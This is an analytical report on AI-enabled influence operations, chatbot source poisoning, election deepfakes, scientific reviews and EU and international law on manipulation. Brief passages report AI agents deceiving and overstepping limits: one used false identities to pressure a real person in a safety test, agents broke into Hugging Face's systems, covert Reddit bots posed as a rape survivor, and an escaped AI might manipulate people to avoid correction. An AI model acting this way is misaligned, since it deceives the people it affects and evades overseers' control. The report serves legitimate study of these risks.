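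Influence operators try to borrow credibility from real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how Russian accounts promoted an "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, OpenAI sampled 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from real academics. The operators used ChatGPT to advertise the articles and to remove wording that might reveal a Russian speaker, but not to write the articles themselves.

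Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. The operation also used Claude to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts, which makes this one of the documented cases closest to an AI swarm. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Google reported the same year that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, mainly for research, translation and drafting. It gave no audience figures.

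Banning an operator from one model does not necessarily stop the operation. OpenAI banned one actor in 2024, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked that actor to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025.

### The first Category 5 operation

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI on 8 October 2026, describes Dark Clark, the highest-rated operation OpenAI has disrupted. The operators used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local researchers and paid them salaries, but the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

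The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Russian propaganda uses Bandera, a wartime nationalist, to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Articles accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one.

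The operation also tried to exploit anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026. It circulated a recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government issued an official denial, according to *OpenAI*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but not how many people believed it or joined the protests because of it.

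AI seems to have done only part of this work. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports, and only sometimes for forged letters, audio scripts or Spanish text, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the centre's employees seem to have written much of its published research themselves. The operation reached politicians because real people and real newspapers carried its material. Among the 30 influence operations OpenAI has studied since early 2024, those that got into established outlets tended to reach larger audiences than those that stayed on social media.

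The operators' own accounts of their success are unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to look for local events they could present as their own work, whether or not they had played any part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines seems to have exaggerated its effects in internal reports through misleading calculations. Operators have to persuade their funders that the campaigns work, so leaked claims of success need independent confirmation. In the Dark Clark case, OpenAI confirmed the press articles and the official reactions, but could not confirm everything the operators claimed.

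### A campaign to silence critics

View counts are a poor measure of an operation that aims to silence a few people. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

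That campaign failed. The company found videos with fewer than ten views, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108 views. But the same user described much larger operations against Chinese dissidents, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The staff ran Chinese models on their own computers, where no foreign company could see how the models were used.

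The user claimed, for example, that operators had provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user said the operators had also created dozens of copies of his account, so that people searching for him would find an impostor. OpenAI found several impostors in search results. It also found that X had restricted his account, which had 11,055 followers, but could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. In another case the operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a dissident who was still alive.

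Such a campaign can affect public opinion without persuading anybody if it silences a critic whose arguments might have convinced readers. The operators combined online abuse with arrests and pressure on relatives, so even a successful case would be weak evidence of what AI could achieve alone.

### Hidden AI in a real community

The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit, described earlier, measured whether AI changed people's minds outside a laboratory. On the forum used in the experiment, someone who posts an opinion can publicly award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters. Some accounts invented relevant experiences, and one posed as a rape survivor.

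The users did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to please the researchers. But they had come to a forum for having their opinions challenged, and a delta can mean that someone accepted one good point without abandoning their position. The researchers did not follow up with the users, and after the public outcry they decided not to publish the results in a journal. The experiment therefore shows that hidden AI can argue successfully with people who invite disagreement, but not that it can change a country's politics.

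AI agents may also deceive particular people as part of a longer task. In a 2026 test by the British AI Security Institute, one agent used false identities to pressure a real person.

### Planting propaganda where chatbots will find it

Attempts to influence chatbots through their sources are easier to document than the effects of those attempts. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. But a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found that the four chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network in 8 per cent.

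The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard based its prompts on falsehoods the network was known to promote, and made some of them deliberately leading. The academics found that chatbots mostly cited the network when reliable sources had written little about the subject. This suggests that an operator has the best chance of influencing chatbots on obscure questions, where the models have few other sources. Neither test measured how often ordinary people ask such questions or whether they believe the answers.

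Articles in established outlets might reach chatbots more effectively than a network of obscure websites. The No Bell and Bogus Bylines campaigns placed articles with real publications, and a chatbot that searches the web could treat those articles as ordinary journalism. OpenAI has not reported any chatbot doing so.

Domestic campaigners now openly compete to influence what chatbots say. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes CampSight, a service from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. Chatbot users may be unable to tell whether an answer draws on a clear policy page published by a campaign, which is ordinary campaigning, or on fake news sites set up for chatbots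 to quote, which is an influence operation.

### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns have used AI much more openly before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 than they did in 2024. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project thinks the new figure is almost certainly too low, because AI can be hard to detect. The figure indicates how widely campaigns have adopted AI, but not how many of the advertisements deceived anyone or whether they worked better than conventional ones.

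Deceptive deepfakes are hard to count because some use words the person really wrote, while others invent the words too. The National Republican Senatorial Committee made a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. The words "AI generated" appeared in small type in a corner. In Georgia, the Republican Mike Collins's campaign made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying, in a speech he never gave, that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

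According to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), political strategists and experts think deepfake campaign advertisements are effective, though strategists have a commercial interest in the methods they sell. The study it cites found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that false videos affect their opinions. These findings make an effect on voting plausible, but the study did not measure votes in Texas or Georgia.

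After immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, mainstream news organisations and at least one member of Congress circulated an AI-generated picture of Pretti on his knees with a gun to his head, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. The article warns that similar fakes could frighten people away from voting. That is a reasonable fear, but the article only gives evidence that people were confused about a killing. It gives no evidence that turnout fell.

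Voters also ask AI for information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source. A slanted assistant would therefore reach many voters in this election, though they would be fairly sceptical of it.

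### Whether AI has changed an election result

Most researchers who looked for large effects of AI on the 2024 elections did not find them. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections that year, and found no evidence that they had changed the results. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 uses of AI from a database of election cases and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Some politicians, for instance, used AI to translate their speeches.

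AI also accounted for little of the misinformation that platforms and fact-checkers found. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. They also note that AI companies investigating influence operations found little evidence that people had widely shared the operations' content. The 1 per cent figure excludes any AI-generated content that nobody recognised as such, and it predates campaigns' wider use of AI in 2026.

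Claims that AI heavily influenced the 2024 elections are usually based on how often people used it. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists who study threats to public information, found AI use in about four fifths of the countries that held competitive elections that year. This does not contradict the Turing Institute's findings, because widespread use alone does not show that AI changed the results.

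The studies that found little effect could easily have missed a small one. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The chatbot campaign in the earlier example gained 0.2 per cent of the electorate, and a pollster would have to question about 240,000 people to reduce the margin to that size. Even then, the poll would show only that opinion had moved, not why. The evidence from 2024 is therefore good reason to reject claims that AI swung millions of votes, but it cannot rule out an effect of a few thousand, which is sometimes enough to decide an election.

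### Why successful operations are hard to see

Investigators mostly find operations that made mistakes. The operators of Trolling Stone and No Bell sometimes removed long dashes from ChatGPT's text to disguise its origin, and at least once left a garbled sentence. A more careful operator would use an open-weight model on a private computer, buy old accounts with real followers and avoid using a foreign chatbot to improve its status reports. Reddit moderators learned about the Zurich accounts because the researchers told them.

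If skill helps an operation both to succeed and to stay hidden, investigators who judge by the operations they catch will underestimate how often operations succeed. As an invented example, suppose that 100 operations run in a year, of which 90 are clumsy and fail and ten are skilful and succeed. If investigators catch 45 of the clumsy ones and one of the skilful ones, they will conclude that about 2 per cent of operations succeed, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

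Some successful operations may have gone undetected, but that does not justify assuming there were many. An operation that changed the views of millions of people would have to reach them, and journalists, rival parties and pollsters would probably notice something odd, as they did in Romania. Publicity can also make a case easier to find, because investigators look harder at a rumour once a government has denied it. Any successes that were missed are therefore more likely to be modest than enormous.

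Slow effects are harder to measure. The United Nations panel describes AI as contributing to a gradual erosion of the reliability of public information. If that erosion affects a whole country, nearly everyone will have encountered AI content or talked to people who have. Researchers would then have no control group and could not separate AI's contribution from the other causes of falling trust.

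Researchers can sometimes instead compare places whose policies happen to differ. For example, Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, while neighbouring countries did not. But a month is too short to reveal a change in public trust that might take ten years, and many Italians could reach the service by other means. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a different version of its assistant and following their opinions for several years, although testing for manipulation this way would mean manipulating some of them.

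## What international scientific reviews conclude

Two international reviews published in 2026 conclude that AI can change people's opinions in experiments, but neither shows that it has damaged a whole society. The United Nations panel's review describes AI's effects on democracy in much stronger terms than the other, but the panel admits that the path from individual conversations to effects on society "remains poorly understood".

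A review can show that a striking result is unusual. For example, some researchers find that tailoring a message to its reader adds about three percentage points to its effect, while others find little or no benefit, so someone who read only one of those studies could easily be misled. Reviewers can also point out questions that nobody has studied, but combining studies does not fill a gap that they all share. If a hundred experiments measure opinions just after a conversation, a review of them cannot show how the participants will vote three years later.

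### Who wrote the reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to include. The report makes no policy recommendations.

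The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. In February 2026, it appointed the 40 candidates the Secretary-General had recommended, according to the United Nations. They come from 37 countries and include computer scientists, economists, doctors and a philosopher. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve in a personal capacity, although some work in the industry. Joelle Barral, for instance, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

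The panel is meant to assess the evidence and leave policy to governments. The resolution restricts it to "the non-military domain", so its report does not cover military AI. Read strictly, this limit would also exclude influence campaigns run by armed forces, even those that target civilians.

At the United Nations launch briefing in July, Ressa said the panel's members had written the report in about a month and a half. She called it "the floor of our concern", because 40 people who have to agree tend to move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) warns that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority if they don't balance credibility among scientists with legitimacy among governments.

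The two reviews are not independent. Bengio led both, and two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel cites that report, and both reviews rely on the British study with 76,977 participants, so their agreement is often based on the same evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is often at least as persuasive in experiments as people with no special expertise, and that its written texts can match those of experts. They list seven experiments as a representative sample. Three of these compared AI with people:

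| What participants read or did | Participants | AI's effect, in percentage points | Human effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Read messages about policy | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Discussed trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

The AI did about as well as people at writing a fixed text and much better in conversation. But the conversations were about simple trivia questions, on which few people have strong beliefs, so the larger gap may be due to the topic rather than the format.

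Two other experiments in the sample come closer to testing hidden influence, which most persuasion research does not examine. In one, 1,506 people wrote about social media using an AI that suggested slanted text. Their own opinions moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the slant. In the other, an AI tried to get 108 people to make mistakes in a realistic task involving long documents, and raised their error rate by 40 points in half an hour. These results make it more plausible that a slanted assistant could manipulate people. However, the second experiment was small, and neither shows how years of use would affect a country.

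A reader who needs an exact number should still check the original study. For example, the review lists an effect of 12 points for the study with 76,977 participants, but the chatbots in that study shifted participants' views by 9.4 points on average.

Bengio and colleagues are much less confident about AI manipulation outside the laboratory. They write that people do use AI to manipulate others, but that there is little systematic evidence that this is widespread or works better than human efforts. They point to the cost of reaching people, competition from opposing views, and the fact that people have more to lose by adopting a false belief in real life than in an experiment. In one of the few results from everyday life, consumer complaints written by AI were an estimated nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people.

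The writers judge it "likely" that AI has contributed to the continuing high level of influence operations and "very likely" that it has contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. They attach no probabilities to these terms, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 90. They make few firm predictions about the future. They say the risk could rise sharply if developers train models on users' reactions and people come to depend on those models, or it could level off because persuasion is difficult in practice.

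The reviews identify large gaps in knowledge. Researchers do not understand how AI manipulation works, whether AI is equally good at instilling true and false beliefs, or how well its effects last under realistic conditions. They also know too little about the role of social media platforms. The evidence for defences is also weak. Labelling text as AI-generated has not been shown to reduce its influence, and people who know a lot about AI are deceived just as often as others.

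The review covers research published before December 2025, so it could not include the experiments in which AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers. Its comparison of AI with ordinary people now understates how persuasive AI can be in a typed conversation. Its caution about real-world effects still fits the evidence, because later investigations have found operations that reached politicians and newspapers but have not measured a change in public opinion.

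Shorter updates appear between editions. The November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

### The UN panel on shared reality

The United Nations panel devotes a chapter to the danger that AI will "erode the shared reality", and describes two causes. The first is that fake material makes it harder to tell what is true (epistemic erosion), lets liars dismiss real evidence as fake (the liar's dividend) and makes opinions look more widely shared than they are (synthetic consensus). The second is that chatbots give whoever controls them a way to persuade people one at a time, through millions of private conversations.

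The panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and the experiments with post-training and prompting support this well. In a later chapter, it argues that harm comes mainly from how companies design and deploy these systems, including whom they target and what they amplify, and much less from any single message.

The panel also cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models give more favourable ratings to countries with tighter media control. If state media fill the training data with praise, a government could slant a foreign company's assistant without the company's help. The study is better evidence than the existence of propaganda websites because it measures the models' output. But it does not show that users adopt the slant, and countries with tight media control differ from others in many ways that could affect their ratings.

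The panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how individual interactions with AI lead to epistemic erosion or to changes in civic participation and social cohesion. The existing evidence consists of "snapshots", such as case studies and figures on product use, and does not follow a society over time.

### Where the panel goes beyond its evidence

That admission is hard to reconcile with some of the panel's other statements. In the chapter on shared reality, the panel writes that the scale of AI disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem", which harms civic participation and democracy. Here the panel presents as established an effect that it later describes as poorly understood. It cites a UN paper on cultural rights and development, which does not measure trust or participation.

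The panel also writes that deepfakes have "heavily" influenced elections in documented cases, citing an article by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. The panel is much more careful in its own summary of election cases, where it writes that some experts blame AI interference while others disagree, and that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". This caution fits the evidence from Slovakia, Romania and New Hampshire, where nobody has isolated the effect of a deepfake on the result.

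Some of the panel's references do not support its claims. For the claim that AI agents can infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus by themselves, it cites a 2019 law article about deepfakes and a 2025 study of politicians who dismiss true stories as misinformation, neither of which tested AI agents. For the claim that synthetic media are making it harder to recognise authentic content, it cites a study of how language models memorise computer code. That is probably a numbering mistake, because a nearly identical sentence elsewhere in the report cites an article on malicious uses of AI. The claims may still be true, and Schroeder and colleagues give a more detailed argument for the danger of AI swarms.

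Elsewhere the panel has good evidence but concludes too much from it. It points out that small open-source models can become as persuasive as leading ones, and concludes that "virtually anyone" could use AI to influence people at scale. This conclusion ignores the cost of the training data and the difficulty of finding an audience. The panel also states that false claims persuade as well as true ones, whereas Bengio and colleagues list whether they do as an open question. The two reviews share a chair and much of their evidence, so the difference suggests that the panel's wording is too confident.

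The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its report quickly, which makes the mistakes understandable. The panel calls the report preliminary and plans to publish its first comprehensive one in 2027.

### Gradual harm or catastrophe

The United Nations panel treats manipulation as both a present risk and a potentially catastrophic one. Its summary of present risks describes a "gradual erosion of information integrity" that can weaken public trust and democratic debate. The panel also warns that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for managing its risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples include malicious uses of AI by inexperienced people in fraud, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation.

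The panel therefore lists disinformation among the possible routes to catastrophe, but does not explain how it would lead to one. A novice with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, whereas a novice running a disinformation campaign would first have to find an audience. The panel describes a slow harm in more detail, but offers no evidence about whether a society could recover from it.

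Bengio and colleagues describe harms ranging from the exploitation of individuals to a loss of public trust, but they do not predict that manipulation will destroy a democracy. They instead link manipulation to catastrophe by suggesting that an AI system that had escaped human control could manipulate people to avoid being corrected. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control.

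The UN panel returned to that subject on 21 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its first thematic brief, which found that the main conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. It concerns control over AI agents, so it adds little to the evidence on whether AI can manipulate a population.

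At an event the same day, Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", The Straits Times reported. By that standard, scientists know that chatbots can influence opinions in experiments, but the permanent loss of a society's ability to govern itself is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about how plausible it is.

### What a ranking of risks can show

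Neither review ranks manipulation against other dangers, but surveys do, and they often put it near the top. The World Economic Forum, which surveys experts and leaders, ranks misinformation and disinformation high among global risks. This does not necessarily conflict with the reviews, which found little proof of large effects, because the Forum asked a different question. Its respondents judged how severe each risk would be over the next two years. They compared all false information, whether or not AI produced it, with dangers such as war and extreme weather. The ranking therefore does not show how AI manipulation compares with other risks from AI, or whether its damage would be permanent.

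Averaging experts' rankings can also put a risk first that none of them considers the greatest. Suppose that 100 experts rank four risks from AI. Half put engineered pandemics first, disinformation second, job losses third and cyberattacks fourth. The other half put cyberattacks first, disinformation second, job losses third and pandemics fourth. Disinformation comes top because its average rank is 2, compared with 2.5 for both pandemics and cyberattacks.

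Experts may also rank disinformation above a deadlier risk because they are almost certain that disinformation will do moderate harm and think the deadlier risk is unlikely. They also read the same news and the same reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. A ranking still shows which dangers worry informed people, which can help a government decide what to investigate. To learn whether experts expect a catastrophe, researchers would have to ask them something more specific, such as the probability that AI manipulation will leave at least one democracy unable to remove its government by 2036.

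## International rules and commitments already in place

No treaty in force specifically forbids using AI to manipulate a population. The closest rule to a ban is a provision of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only AI systems sold or used in the EU and applies only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Human rights law protects people's opinions in most of the world, but it binds states rather than companies. Most of the other commitments are voluntary.

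### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids outright. The first proposal for the law banned only subliminal techniques, which work below the level of consciousness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led the EU to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025.

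Suppose that a company runs a popular assistant in an EU country that is about to elect a president. Its managers secretly instruct the model to stress facts that favour one candidate, to leave out facts that hurt her, and to deny having a preference if a user asks. The company breaks the ban only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The company does. Its headquarters could be in California, because the Act covers providers established outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.
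2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The false denial is deceptive.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The managers' instructions are good evidence of the aim.
4. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made. Votes are secret, so a regulator would have to infer this from surveys or experiments.
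5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people, to another person or to a group.

The last condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The Act's preamble describes such harm mainly as damage to people's health or finances, although it leaves room for other harms and includes those that accumulate over time. A citizen who votes under a false impression is not injured and loses no money. A regulator could argue that a distorted election harms the whole electorate, but the wording leaves this unclear. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation may do little harm to each individual yet cause large-scale harm to society. The ban therefore applies much more clearly to a chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings than to one that gradually misinforms a country.

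The second condition also becomes doubtful if the managers remove the instruction to deny a preference, because each answer would then be accurate and the Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The regulator would have to show that secretly selecting the facts was itself manipulative. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intends to manipulate, so a company could not escape it just by showing that the slant was accidental.

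Another part of the Act fits this example better. It classifies AI systems intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour as "high-risk", whether or not anyone can prove harm. Their providers must assess the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. But the Act does not forbid such systems, and a company that hides its purpose is unlikely to register one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement.

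### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, under guidelines from the European Commission. The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 3.5 billion. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that each case requires its own assessment.

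The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect. The Forum says they became enforceable on 2 August 2025, whereas a review published by the Council of the European Union gives the date as 2 August 2026 and reports that countries were still designating their authorities. The dates probably differ because the rules on fines took effect a year before the rules on market surveillance. Either way, the lack of cases is poor evidence that companies are complying.

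The ban also has a large exception, because the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. DLA Piper (2025) confirms that this exception extends to the prohibited practices. An army's influence operation would usually fall outside the ban. A government that manipulated its own voters to win an election would find it harder to justify this as national security, but the authority responsible for stopping it might answer to that government.

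In the best-known case of suspected election manipulation, the EU has so far relied on the Digital Services Act rather than Article 5 of the AI Act. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential election. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. It is better suited to AI swarms than Article 5, because platforms must address the risk even if nobody knows who runs the accounts.

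### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The Act also contains transparency duties, which the European Commission connects with "manipulation at scale" and dates from 2 August 2026. Four of them, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, are relevant to mass manipulation:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
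- Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this, though the rule is lighter for satire and art.
- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December to start marking their output, according to SAIG, a website on AI regulation. A voluntary code explains how to comply with the marking and labelling duties, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

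The slanted assistant in the earlier example could meet all of these duties. Its users know they are talking to a machine, and Article 50 does not require the company to disclose whose interests the assistant serves. The operator of a swarm would constantly break the rules, because its personas pretend to be people, but someone who already relies on fake identities is unlikely to label them as AI.

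The marking duty is more promising because it falls on the company that provides the model, which may obey the law even when the user does not. But rewriting a short passage can easily remove its marks, and an operator can run an open-weight model without any marking software. The exception for reviewed text is also wide. If a European newspaper had edited and taken responsibility for an article pitched by the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines, the article would not have needed a label, even if AI had written every word.

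### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act also regulates the models that assistants and other products run on. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply.

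Every company that follows the Code must examine four systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists these as harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions both persuasion and deception, and highlights long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The Code comes closer than any other existing instrument to describing the catastrophic scenario.

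Before releasing a model, a company that follows the Code has to describe how the model could lead to each kind of harm, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then report its reasoning to the AI Office. The company chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same test result and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can question those decisions, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies for breaking the underlying law.

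Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty to manage systemic risks is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it is meeting its legal duties.

In the slanted-assistant example, the Code would require the company to study whether its model could manipulate a population, but would rely heavily on the company's own report of its findings. Managers who had ordered the slant could leave it out of that report. The Code is therefore more likely to prevent manipulation by a company's customers than by the company itself.

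The Act's threshold also leaves out smaller models trained to persuade. In the British experiments, the small Llama matched a version of GPT-4o, and training a model of that size takes far less computing power than the threshold. The AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI that deals directly with democracy. It opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), and countries outside Europe can join. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

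Under Article 5, each country that joins must take measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. It must also seek to protect its democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". Other articles cover identifying AI-generated content and telling people when they are interacting with AI. Countries must also assess whether to ban uses of AI that they consider incompatible with democracy, but the convention leaves the decision to them.

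These duties are broad but weak, because they set aims and leave governments to choose the means. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that a country may rely on administrative measures or laws it already has. It lists cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and measures against disinformation as examples of protecting people's ability to form opinions. It also states that the convention does not change existing standards on freedom of expression.

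The convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the lack of clarity about companies, which develop and deploy much of the technology. The slanted assistant could therefore face strict rules in one member country and a voluntary code in another.

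The convention does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities are still expected to comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, so Opinio Juris overstates the national security exception when it calls it a "blanket exemption". But a government that claims the exception does not have to follow the convention's own procedures for those activities, so other members have less opportunity to examine what it is doing.

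Each member must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the members within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order it to stop. These measures might help governments that want to protect their elections, but they would do little to restrain a government intent on controlling the vote.

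The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that by October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three member states still have to ratify. China, Russia and Iran, where many of the influence operations described earlier originated, have not signed.

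### The right to form an opinion

Older human rights treaties cover part of this problem. The most important is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. More than 170 states belong to it, including the United States, Russia and Iran. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions "without interference", with no exceptions. Article 19 also protects freedom of expression, but states may restrict expression by law when necessary to protect, for example, other people's rights or national security. Article 25 gives citizens the right to vote in genuine elections that guarantee the free expression of the voters' will. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, a ban that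 could cover a campaign that falsely convinced a population that a neighbouring country had attacked.

In 1996 the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted Article 25 to mean that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". A government that secretly programmed a national chatbot to mislead its citizens before an election would probably violate this standard. But the committee did not define manipulative interference, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary campaigning, which also changes people's opinions and which Article 19 protects.

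The covenant requires governments to protect people from abuses by others, including companies, though it does not bind companies directly. A state that ignored a slanted AI assistant might therefore violate the covenant even if the state had not created the slant. If it intervened, it would still have to respect the free expression of the company and its users.

The covenant is harder to apply to foreign campaigns because each state owes its duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Lawyers disagree about whether a state has any duties to people in another country whom it reaches only online. A Peruvian parent misled by a Russian operation could ask Peru for protection but would find it much harder to bring a claim against Russia.

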